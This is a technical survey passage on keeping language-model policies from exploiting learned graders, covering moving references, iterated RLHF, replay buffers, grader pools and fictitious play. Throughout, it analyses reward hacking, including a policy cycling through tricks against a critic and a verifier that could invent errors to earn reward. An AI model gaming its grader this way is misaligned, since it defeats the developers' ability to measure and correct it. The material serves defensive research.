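In language-model training, the lagging copy may be of the policy instead of the grader. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaces the fixed reference in the usual KL penalty with a moving average of the policy's weights. The resetting that Ackermann and colleagues found helpful is a version of this idea that updates the reference periodically.

Zhang and Ba derive when the gap between the policy and its reference stays bounded. Let m be the fraction of its old weights that the reference keeps at each update. Let c be the product of the learning rate, the penalty's coefficient and the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The gap settles smoothly if c is at most m, settles with oscillations if c is between m and 1 + m, and diverges if c is larger. The derivation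 treats the reward's gradient as nearly constant, so it doesn't cover a grader that changes in response to the policy.

The small game can include that reaction. With a reference θ̄ that follows the policy at rate α, and an ordinary grader with no lag or penalty, the rules are

dθ/dt = −ψ − β(θ − θ̄), dθ̄/dt = α(θ − θ̄), dψ/dt = τθ,

and the cubic is

λ³ + (α + β)λ² + τλ + ατ = 0.

The stability criterion is (α + β)τ > ατ, which holds whenever β is positive. So a lagging copy of the policy, used as a reference, stabilizes the game, although a lagging copy of the grader destabilizes it. With α = β = 0.1 and τ = 1, the oscillation shrinks by about 27% per lap, the same as with a fixed reference. At α = 2 it shrinks by only 6%, because the reference follows the policy too closely to provide much resistance. A moving reference also removes the misleading slope that a fixed reference left in the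 grader at the resting point.

A moving reference has a drawback when the grader stops learning. If the grader is frozen at slope ψ, a fixed reference stops the policy at a distance of |ψ|/β from where it started. A moving reference follows the policy, so it only slows the policy to α/(α + β) of its usual speed and never stops it. With α = β = 0.1, the policy keeps drifting away from the good output at half speed. The moving reference also does not slow the grader or average out its errors.

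Zhang and Ba report large gains, but they both moved the reference and calculated the KL penalty more precisely, using the exact probabilities of the most likely tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 50.8% to 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. A 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Zhang and Ba describe the rewards in such tasks as reliable, so these results provide little evidence about how a moving reference would perform against a learned grader whose errors the policy can exploit.

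## Freezing the grader and retraining it in rounds

A periodic target network keeps a copy fixed for k steps and then replaces it. Developers who train on human preferences treat the whole reward model similarly, but they freeze it for hundreds or thousands of policy steps and collect new labels before retraining it. Researchers call this repeated cycle iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each round gives the policy a steady target and the grader fresh labels on what the policy has learned to write. Most studies combine the two, so it is hard to tell which one prevents exploitation.

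### One round

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, each round begins with the current policy writing two answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers fit a reward model to a labeler's choices between the answers, freeze it, and train the policy against it for 6,000 steps with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO. The resulting policy writes the answers for the next round.

Developers using this procedure choose how long to freeze the grader, which determines how far the policy can move before anyone corrects the grader. The new labels can come from people, a larger model, or the grader itself with extra computation. The grader can train on only the newest labels or on labels from every round. Each model can continue from where it stopped or restart from an earlier checkpoint.

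### Blocks of steps in the small game

The limit on phase length given earlier assumed equal phases. More generally, suppose the policy moves by a total step h₁ against a frozen grader, and the grader then moves by h₂ against the policy's new output. One round gives

θ′ = θ − h₁ψ, ψ′ = ψ + h₂θ′,

which has the matrix

[ 1  −h₁ ]
[ h₂  1 − h₁h₂ ].

The determinant is 1, so a round cannot shrink distances in every direction, and the pair never converges, whatever the block lengths. The trace is 2 − h₁h₂. When h₁h₂ is below 4, the trace lies between −2 and 2 and the path stays on an ellipse. The swings grow without limit if h₁h₂ is 4 or more.

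At a learning rate of 0.1, blocks of 10 steps give h₁ = h₂ = 1. If the policy starts at θ = 1 with a flat grader, it ends successive rounds at 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 1, and this cycle repeats forever. Blocks of 25 steps give h₁h₂ = 6.25, and the distance from the center soon quadruples every round.

Whether the motion stays bounded depends only on the product h₁h₂, so the grader can stay frozen for many policy steps if it then changes very little. With 100 policy steps and 3 grader steps per round, h₁h₂ is 3. If the policy starts at the good output and the grader starts with a slope of 0.5, the policy ends successive rounds at −5, 5 and 0, and then the cycle repeats. The motion is bounded, but the policy spends much of its time far from the good output.

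The outcome changes if labelers judge quality directly and the grader fits its slope to their labels, as in an earlier example. The grader's best response is then ψ = θ, so if the developers retrain it fully before each freeze, each round moves the policy from θ to (1 − h₁)θ. With ten steps per round, the policy reaches the good output in one round. With 25, its distance from that output grows by a factor of 1.5 every round. The labels are equally fresh and accurate in both cases. The longer freeze fails because the policy keeps following a slope that was right only near where the freeze began.

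### Four rounds with a simulated labeler

Wolf and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the labeler and treated its scores as the true reward. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the labels had 70 or 160 million. The researchers ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for almost every setting.

| Choice | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
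| Labels for the reward model | newest round; all rounds joined; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | joining all rounds worked best; the sample was slightly better than the newest round |
| Reward given to the policy | newest reward model; mean or minimum of all models' scores; average of their weights | little difference at 70 million parameters; the mean and minimum improved most at 160 million |
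| Policy's starting point | original model; previous policy; a point between the previous round's start and end | the original model was the most robust |

In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive at similar divergences with every way of combining the labels, as long as the policy restarted from the original model. The gap between the reward model's score and the true reward narrowed from round to round. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setting.

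When the policy restarts, each round is also a small test of robustness, because a new policy trains against a frozen grader for a fixed number of steps. The later graders resisted exploitation better than the first. In the setting that used only the newest labels, every grader learned from the same number of comparisons, so the improvement must have come from which answers the labeler compared. This is good evidence that retraining can make a grader harder to exploit, but only by policies that use the same algorithm, starting model and number of steps. The co-training experiments in earlier sections lacked such a test.

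Combining the labels from all rounds probably helped more by adding data than by keeping examples of old exploits. By the fourth round, the combined set held four times as many comparisons as the newest set. The fixed-size sample, which also included labels from every round, did only slightly better than the newest labels alone.

Continuing from the previous policy worked badly. These policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their mean true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become less varied. In the two-answer example from an earlier section, with a 1-point gap, a policy that starts at 10% good answers takes about 13 units of time to reach 50%, while one that an exploit has left at 0.1% takes about 1,013. Retraining the grader corrects the score at once, but the policy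 learns slowly because it rarely produces the good answer.

### Restarts and old labels

Restarting also has a drawback, as the small game with quality labels shows. Suppose every policy restarts at θ = 1 and takes ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The first grader learns from outputs near 1, so its slope is 1 and the policy reaches 0. If the next grader learns only from outputs near 0, its slope is 0 and the restarted policy stays at 1. The policy then ends successive rounds at 0, 1, 0 and 1, because each grader retains nothing the previous one learned about the starting point.

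Keeping all the labels stops this cycle. In the second round, equal numbers of labels from around 1 and 0 give a slope of 0.5, and the policy ends at 0.5. Every later round gives the same slope and the same policy.

Wolf and colleagues connect this kind of resting point to performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's outputs gives back the same reward model. Repeated retraining provably converges to such a model when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the policy's outputs respond only mildly to changes in the reward model. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates the last condition, since a small change in the reward can lead to a very different policy. In the example, changing the grader's slope by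 1 moves the trained policy by h₁, and retraining on only the newest labels converges when h₁ is below 1.

A performatively stable grader can still be easy to exploit. The grader with slope 0.5 is stable for policies that start at 1 and train for ten steps. A policy that trains for twenty steps reaches the good output, and one that trains for forty passes it and ends at −1. This stability is specific to one training procedure, so training for more steps may be enough to break it.

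### New labels from people

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had already run such rounds with human labelers and policies of up to 52 billion parameters. Their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of good responses in the training data. They therefore trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies.

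Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which would narrow the new data. To limit this, the researchers collected comparisons from several snapshots of the policy at once, including some from different rounds. The labels became harder to predict as the responses improved. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between responses from the early models, 70% for those chosen by best-of-n sampling, and 67% for those from the policies trained in rounds.

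To test whether the source of the labels mattered apart from their number, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only early comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. They then trained a policy against each model with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set. Labels on better responses therefore helped more than additional labels on early ones. However, the mixed set included best-of-n responses, so the experiment does not show how much the retrained policies contributed on their own.

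Fresh labels help only if the labelers answer a useful question. Earlier in Bai and colleagues' project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed displeasure. In conversations that tested for harmful behavior, crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. More rounds of the same labeling would not have supplied those examples. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on more prompts about helpfulness, and they proposed asking labelers for the best response in future.

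### A steady target or fresh labels

In the experiment by Chi and colleagues described in the first section, the student exploited a frozen discriminator but not a continually updated one. Freezing itself may not have caused the exploitation, because the frozen discriminator was also out of date. Chi and colleagues trained it for two epochs on the responses of a student that had finished only its warm-up, and never retrained it on the student's later responses. The two discriminators therefore differed both in whether they changed as the student trained and in whether they received fresh labels. The experiment doesn't show whether a discriminator frozen for 100 steps at a time, and retrained in between, would have done as well as a continually updated one.

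Even in the runs with continual updates, responses grew somewhat longer. On the main test set, the 7-billion-parameter student's responses averaged 345 tokens before training and 414 afterwards, while the teacher's averaged 329. Longer answers are not necessarily exploits, and the student's scores improved. But Chi and colleagues chose which checkpoints to report partly by whether their response length was acceptable, so the reported lengths may understate any drift.

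*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* steadied the discriminator's target while keeping fresh labels. It replaced half of the new student responses in each discriminator batch with ones the student had written over roughly the previous 16 steps, paired with the teacher's responses to the same prompts. The amount of discriminator training stayed the same, and the student still trained only on its current responses. Average scores across four chat benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below chance once, compared with six times without the old responses.

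The explanation starts from the best possible discriminator score for a response, which is, up to a constant,

log(teacher's probability / probability among the student responses used in training).

In the paper's example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The best discriminator then scores A higher than B by log 16, or about 2.8 points. If half of the student's training responses come from a recent period when it gave the two answers equally often, the gap shrinks to about 2.0, so the reward reacts less to the student's latest change.

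Adding old responses to the grader's data would make the original small game worse. If half of the data come from a moving average of the policy with α = τ = 1, the swing more than doubles each lap. This happens because old outputs on one side of the good output push the slope the wrong way after the policy has crossed to the other side. With the score −ψx², old outputs on both sides push ψ in the correct direction. Whether old data help depends on whether the grader can mark several kinds of output as bad at once. A large discriminator presumably can, but a memory of 16 steps would no longer contain examples of an exploit that returns after a few hundred.

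Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example of the opposite case, a steady target without new labels, in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their grader, Rubric-ARM, consists of a rubric writer that lists criteria for answering a prompt and a judge that uses them to choose between two answers. Both are based on an 8-billion-parameter model, and both earn reward when the judge's choice matches an existing preference label. The researchers train the judge with the rubric writer frozen, then the rubric writer with the judge frozen. While the judge trains, they reuse one rubric for each example so that its task stays the same.

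Xu and colleagues prove, under an assumption about gradient sizes, that gradients are less noisy when training the judge than when training the rubric writer. This supports training the judge first, but it does not compare alternating between the two with training both at once. Reusing a rubric also leaves one source of randomness, since the judge keeps fitting whichever rubric the writer happened to produce.

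In the paper's experiments, training the judge first gave an average of 74.8% on ten tests of the grader, compared with 72.4% for the reverse order. Nearly three-quarters of this difference came from a single test of precise instruction-following, where the score was 41.9% with the judge trained first and 24.4% with the reverse order. Neither of the paper's two ablations tested simultaneous updates. The setting is also easier than co-training, because improving either the judge or the rubric writer while the other is fixed raises the same accuracy, whereas the policy and grader in the small game work against each other.

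*EvoLM* comes closest to varying only how steady the grader is, and the length of its phases made little difference. Together with the results of Wolf, Bai and their colleagues, this suggests that fresh labels provide most of the protection against exploitation, and that freezing the grader is useful mainly for practical reasons. It lets developers collect labels in batches, check the new grader before using it, and train the policy on a reward function that stays the same from one step to the next.

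### When the verifier supplies the labels

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model in rounds to write mathematical proofs. Its grader, a verifier, lists the errors in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts scored the first proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs. The verifier could still earn this reward on a flawed proof if it gave the right score but invented the errors, so the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported errors were real. With this feedback, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same.

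In each round, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first, then started the proof writer from the verifier's weights and trained it on the verifier's scores. From the second round onward, the verifier started from a checkpoint that combined the skills of verifying and writing proofs. Each round built on the last, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results from restarts.

As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the labeling. The verifier analyzed each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked the errors the verifier reported. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real error, the proof received a 1. The researchers either discarded the remaining proofs or had experts label them. In the last two rounds, this process replaced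 human labels entirely, and its labels agreed well with those of experts in quality checks.

These new labels still depend on the grader. Repeated checking can make them reliable for some errors that a single analysis usually misses. If one analysis catches an error 5% of the time, at least one of 64 independent analyses will catch it 96% of the time. But if one analysis catches an error only once in a thousand attempts, the figure is 6%. Most proofs with that error would receive a 1, and retraining would then teach the verifier to approve them.

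Human experts graded the final model's competition proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, so it evidently learned much more than how to satisfy its verifier. But these proofs had gone through an extensive search and up to 64 verification attempts each. The experiments also did not test how long a new proof writer could train against the final verifier before learning to exploit it.

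### Rising scores during a freeze

While the grader is frozen, the policy's score usually rises smoothly, whether or not its outputs are improving. The three-round cycle from the small game, with 100 policy steps and 3 grader steps per round, is an example.

| Freeze | Grader's slope | Policy's output | Policy's score | Distance from the good output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 → −5 | 0 → 2.5 | grows from 0 to 5 |
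| 2 | −1 | −5 → 5 | −5 → 5 | falls to 0, then returns to 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 → 0 | −2.5 → 0 | falls from 5 to 0 |

The score rises linearly during every freeze. It gains 2.5 points in both the first and third, although the policy gets steadily worse in one and steadily better in the other. A frozen grader also can't produce the oscillations that would warn of trouble in continual co-training. The drop in score between freezes is more informative because it shows how much the retrained grader's scores differ from the old one's, but it appears only after the policy has finished the phase.

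Bai and colleagues looked for exploitation of the reward model while it was frozen. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized policies against one model while tracking the other's scores. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the other model gave lower scores. They cautioned that both models might share weaknesses.

A short calculation shows what such a check can miss. Suppose true quality has slope g along the direction in which the policy moves. The training grader's slope is g + c + d and the second grader's is g + c + d′. The error c is common to both, while d and d′ are separate, and all three are independent and average zero. A short freeze moves the policy by h(g + c + d). If C is the variance of c, and D that of d, the average gains are

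training score: h(g² + C + D),

second score: h(g² + C),

true quality: hg².

The difference between the two scores shows D but not C. Near the best output, where g = 0, the second score still rises by hC although quality has stopped improving. C may be large because it includes any labeler bias, which averaging reward models also fails to remove.

Average scores can also hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which most influence further training. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of their reward model's scores with that of the true reward, after putting both on the same scale. At high KL divergence, the distributions moved apart again in every round, fastest in the first. Outside a simulation, developers have no true reward to compare with. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots from different points in training, and found that the measured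 improvements did not match the reward model's predictions. Such comparisons are slow and expensive, but they can reveal an error that both reward models share, unless the people judging the snapshots make the same error.

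## Training against a pool of past graders

Developers who retrain a grader in rounds normally stop using the old versions. But a retrained grader can miss an exploit that its predecessor caught, because the policy has stopped producing that exploit and the newest data contain no examples. With a grader pool, developers keep the old graders and use their scores, sampled or combined, to train the policy.

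### Two exploits and graders that catch one each

Suppose a policy can use exploit A or exploit B, and each grader catches only one of them. An exploit scores 0 if the grader catches it and 1 otherwise. The first grader catches B, so the policy learns to use A. The developers retrain the grader on those outputs, and it now catches A but no longer catches B. The policy goes back to B, and the cycle repeats forever, with every round ending in a policy whose exploit scores 1.

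If the policy is instead trained on the average score of two stored graders, one that catches exploit A and one that catches exploit B, each exploit averages 0.5 and switching between them gains nothing. If a good answer scores 0.6 with each grader, the policy does best by giving good answers. With only the newest grader, the exploit it missed always scored higher than a good answer.

A real pool grows one grader at a time and starts out unbalanced. The table below leaves out the good answer. In each round, the policy picks the exploit with the higher average score over all graders so far. The developers then add a grader that catches the exploit the policy has used more often so far. In a tie, each side repeats its last choice.

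| Round | Stored graders that catch A, B | Average score of A, B | Policy uses | New grader catches | Policy's choice against the newest grader only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | A | A | A |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | A | A | B |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 0.33, 0.67 | B | A | A |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 0.25, 0.75 | B | A | B |
| 5 | 4, 1 | 0.20, 0.80 | B | B | A |
| 6 | 4, 2 | 0.33, 0.67 | B | B | B |
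| 7 | 4, 3 | 0.43, 0.57 | B | B | A |
| 8 | 4, 4 | 0.50, 0.50 | B | B | B |
| 9 | 4, 5 | 0.56, 0.44 | A | B | A |

With the pool, the policy uses A for 2 rounds, B for 6, A for 10, B for 14, and so on. The runs get longer, but the pool becomes more even. The best exploit's average score peaks at 0.80 in round 5, then at 0.69, 0.64 and 0.61 in later rounds.

### Fictitious play

The table is an example of fictitious play, a method George Brown proposed in 1951 for solving two-player zero-sum games. In each round, each player makes the best response to the other's average play so far. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's process updated the players' beliefs in a different order from the modern textbook version.

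Write Aᵢⱼ = 1 if grader i catches exploit j, and 0 if it does not. Let x be the shares of the different graders in the pool, and y the shares of the different exploits among past policies. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in every finite zero-sum game

maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ → 0.

The first term is the catch rate that the best single grader would have had against all past policies. The second is the pool's catch rate on the exploit it catches least often. In the example, these are 75% and 44% after 8 rounds, a gap of 31 percentage points. The gap shrinks to 14 points after 32 rounds and 5 after 200.

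Robinson's theorem implies more about the grader than the convergence theorems for gradient training do. If the developers freeze the pool, no exploit in the matrix can escape it much more often than even the best mix of graders would allow. This guarantee covers only exploits in the matrix, and it assumes that each side finds an exact best response.

### The average settles and the latest model doesn't

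In the example, the policies' average converges to half A and half B, but each policy still uses one exploit all the time. The policy sticks with an exploit until enough new graders have caught it to change the pool's balance. As the pool grows, each round changes the averages less, so each switch takes longer. The newest grader catches only one exploit. If it were frozen and used alone, it would fail as quickly as the first grader did, so developers who want the protection must keep the whole pool.

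Averaging the stored graders' weights is not a substitute for averaging their scores. Suppose a grader has one ReLU unit and scores an output x as v·max(0, wx). A grader with w = 1 and v = −1 penalizes positive outputs, and one with w = −1 and v = −1 penalizes negative outputs. Averaging their scores gives −|x|/2, which penalizes both, but averaging their weights gives w = 0 and v = −1, which scores every output 0. Weight averaging worked for reward models fine-tuned from the same network, as described earlier, because their weights stayed close together.

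The same applies to policies. If one policy always outputs −1 and another always outputs 1, averaging their strategies means choosing one of them at random for each prompt. Averaging their parameters gives a policy that always outputs 0, which neither original policy ever outputs.

Game theorists distinguish average-iterate convergence, where the average of the strategies over all rounds settles, from last-iterate convergence, where the current strategies settle. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) notes that learning methods generally guarantee only average-iterate convergence. No-regret methods are those whose average score approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) finds that, under some technical conditions, achieving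 the best possible regret can itself force the current strategies to oscillate.

Some methods make the last iterate converge without storing past graders. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) lists optimistic gradient descent-ascent and the extragradient method among the methods that do this in zero-sum games. The optimistic method uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which anticipates the other player's next move. In the small game with steps of 0.1, ordinary simultaneous steps enlarge the swing by 37% per lap, whereas the optimistic method shrinks it by about 27%, though it still converges to the flat grader.

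*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a general way to convert one learning method into another whose last iterates are the first method's averages. The conversion requires each player's payoff to be linear in the strategies. This condition holds when a strategy is a set of probabilities for choosing from a list of exploits, but not when it is the weights of a neural network.

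### How slow the averages can be

Robinson's proof implies that the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds, where m and n are the numbers of choices for the two players. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was t^(−1/2), which the two-exploit example matches. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved this using the n × n identity matrix, which describes the game above with n exploits and n graders that catch one each. In that game, the gap may shrink only as t^(−1/n). Ignoring constants, halving the gap takes 4 times as many rounds at Karlin's rate and 1,024 times as many at the slower rate with ten exploits.

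The construction requires ties to be broken unfavorably again and again. Preliminary simulations by Daskalakis and Pan suggested the faster rate when ties are broken at random. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) cites a later proof of the faster rate for the identity matrix when ties are broken in a fixed order, but gives a different game in which Karlin's conjecture fails without adversarial tie-breaking. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) constructs games in which fictitious play converges even more slowly under fixed tie-breaking, and leaves open which properties of a game ensure the faster rate.

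*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives games with many equilibria in which even the averages do not settle on a single point. They approach the set of equilibria but keep moving within it, regardless of how ties are broken. This would do little harm to a grader pool, because every mixture in that set protects equally well against the worst exploit.

### Old outputs and old networks

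The practical version that uses the fewest resources stores the policy's old outputs instead of old graders. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) trained a network to make simulated images look real, and found that the network could reintroduce flaws the discriminator had forgotten. Half of each discriminator batch therefore came from the current network and half from a buffer of earlier images. After each step, half a batch of new images replaced randomly chosen images in the buffer.

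A buffer of this kind also loses old images over time. If it holds 50 batches, each stored image has a 99% chance of surviving a step, so half of the images from any given step are gone after 69 more. A moving average of the grader's weights with m = 0.99 discounts past weights at the same rate. The buffer's advantage is that the grader trains on old and new failures together and can learn to catch both if it has enough capacity, which the graders in the two-exploit example lacked.

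Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Fictitious GAN*, stored past versions of both networks. The discriminator trains against a mixture of outputs from past generators, and the generator trains against a mixture of past discriminators. They proved that the average of the generators' output distributions converges to the distribution of the real data. As with fictitious play, this result applies to the average over all the generators, not to the last one.

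The proof requires each network to reach its best response, and this requirement matters in the small game. The score there is linear, so averaging the scores of all past graders is the same as averaging their slopes. A policy that takes small gradient steps against the average follows a lagging copy of the grader, and the lag grows with the pool. The policy's swings then grow without limit, as they did with a slow target network. Fictitious play avoids this because both players choose from a finite set and switch to a full best response each round.

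### A replay buffer for a language-model critic

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applied a buffer to language models that learn to reason from expert answers. The same model acts as the policy, which answers a question, and as the critic, which reasons about a pair of answers and then says which is the expert's or declares a tie. On math problems, the critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

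Half of the critic's training pairs contain answers from the current batch, and the rest come from a buffer that stores every past policy answer. The critic makes a new judgment of each pair, so only the answers are old.

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy on DeepMath, a set of math problems.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
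| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason before judging | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Without the buffer, the method did no better than plain imitation of the expert answers, at 35.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points from the limited number of test problems, so the order of the lowest three rows means little. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

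The training curves are more informative. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, while the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks. The critic eventually declared a tie every time, probably because a tie earns it 0.55 and random guessing earns it 0.5. The policy then gets 0.6 for every answer, so its score is as flat as the resting grader's in the small game, and it stops learning.

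The buffer did not remove oscillation in every case. The rewards of both roles still oscillated when a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write poetry, although the poems improved overall. An unlimited buffer also dilutes old exploits as it grows. An exploit that appeared in only 10 of the first 300 steps would make up about 1.7% of the critic's training pairs after step 300 and about 0.17% after step 3,000.

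Cai and colleagues used the final critic to choose among answers, but did not train a new policy against it. When the critic judged a knockout tournament between 16 answers, accuracy rose from 41.6% for a single answer to 53.6%. This is a mild test of the frozen critic, because selecting from 16 samples can move the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most log 16, or about 2.8. The policies that Wolf and colleagues trained moved much farther than that from their starting points.

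### Choosing opponents for a StarCraft league

The largest experiments with pools come from games, where the pool contains past opponents. A strategy that beats only the latest opponent resembles an exploit that works only on the latest grader, though opponents differ from graders because the rules of the game determine who wins.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles. The algorithm keeps a set of strategies for each player and a table of how each combination performs. It uses the table to calculate a mixture of the stored strategies, trains an approximate best response to that mixture by reinforcement learning, adds the response to the set, and fills in the new table entries. Putting all the weight on the newest strategy gives ordinary alternation, and equal weights give fictitious play.

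In round 5 of the exploit example, four stored graders catch exploit A and one catches exploit B, so with equal weights B scores 0.8. Solving the game for the stored graders instead gives each kind of grader a total weight of one half, so duplicates no longer distort the weighting, and the best exploit's score falls to 0.5 immediately. The drawback is that solving the game requires a payoff table, which has 10,000 entries for two players with 100 strategies each and needs 201 more when each player adds a strategy.

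In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained the AlphaStar agents in a league of this general kind. The league saved almost 900 frozen copies of the agents over 44 days of training. A main agent spent 35% of its games on self-play, 50% on past players, and 15% on players it had forgotten how to beat and past "main exploiters". Main exploiters were agents whose only task was to beat the current main agents. "League exploiters" looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. The league periodically reset exploiters to a model trained on human games, which kept their strategies varied.

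The league sampled a past player more often if the learning agent had trouble beating it. If x is the agent's chance of beating that player, the default weight is (1 − x)^p, where the positive constant p sets how strongly training concentrates on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues explain that equal weights waste games on opponents the agent always beats and let the agent ignore a rare but strong counter-strategy.

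The experiment compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setting, with one map and one of the game's three races. Elo measures playing strength against a fixed set of test agents. The last column is the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
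| All past versions, equal weights | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against a pool of past versions reduced forgetting but slowed learning considerably. Mixing in self-play recovered the lost strength without bringing back the forgetting. This supports the half-and-half batches that Cai and colleagues used, although they mixed old and new outputs rather than opponents.

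The exploiters mattered even more for robustness. Vinyals and colleagues measured how hard each league was to exploit by letting every league choose its best mixture of agents against the others. A league with only main agents scored 6%. Adding main exploiters raised the score to 35%, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 62%. The main agent's Elo rose from 1,540 to 1,693 and then to 1,824. Past versions expose only the weaknesses that the main agents happened to find while trying to win, whereas exploiters search for new ones.

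Exploiters don't guarantee variety, however. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt a smaller league on the AlphaStar design and found that its agents improved steadily but the league had severely limited strategic diversity. AlphaStar itself ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but Vinyals and colleagues caution that their online matches did not measure how easily someone could exploit it through repeated play.

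### Ensembles trained at one time

A reward-model ensemble also combines several graders, but developers train them all at once on the same labels, so they differ because of random choices in training. Each grader in a pool was trained on the outputs of a different policy, so disagreements within the pool are more likely to involve exploits that a policy has already tried.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models both for training policies and for choosing among finished answers. A policy aligned to one reward model could score poorly on another trained on the same data, and averaging can reduce errors that differ between models in this way. Ensembles generalized better than single models, and did best when their members came from separate pretraining runs instead of separate fine-tuning runs. But they did not eliminate reward hacking,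 because all the members made similar errors on some exploits.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the resources ensembles need or make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs whose members share all of one network except the final layer, and others that give each member a small set of added weights (LoRA). In the comparison it cites, the LoRA version was more effective against reward hacking. Sharing more of the network saves memory, but the members then have more errors in common.

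### The cost of remembering

A slowly updated grader can also still catch some old exploits, but it is equally slow to learn about new ones. A pool keeps the past graders, so the current one can learn quickly without losing that coverage, but it takes more storage. A 7-billion-parameter grader takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a pool of 20 takes up about 280 gigabytes. A buffer of past answers is much smaller, since a million 400-token answers at four bytes per token take up 1.6 gigabytes.

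| Method | Graders run per output | Response to a new exploit | Memory of old exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow grader | 1 | slow | fades slowly |
| Buffer of old outputs | 1 | depends on the share of new outputs | lasts while examples remain |
| Pool, average score | all, or 1 sampled at random | slower as the pool grows | lasts, but diluted |
| Pool, lowest score | all | immediate once one grader catches it | lasts |

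Averaging scores over a pool of graders can severely dilute the effect of a new one. Suppose a new exploit scores 1 with all 20 stored graders and a good answer scores 0.6. The first new grader that gives the exploit 0 lowers its average only to 0.95. The developers must add 14 such graders in total before the good answer scores higher. Dilution also grows with the number of exploits. If each of ten graders gives 0 to a different one of ten exploits and 1 to the rest, every exploit averages 0.9.

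Taking the lowest score solves both problems, since one grader that catches an exploit brings the exploit's score to 0. The developers must take the minimum separately for each output. A policy that spreads evenly over the ten exploits earns an average of 0.9 from every grader, so training against the grader with the lowest average score would not help. Taking the minimum also means that a single grader's mistake can reject a good answer. If each of ten graders independently gives a good answer 0 by mistake 5% of the time, the pool rejects 40% of good answers.

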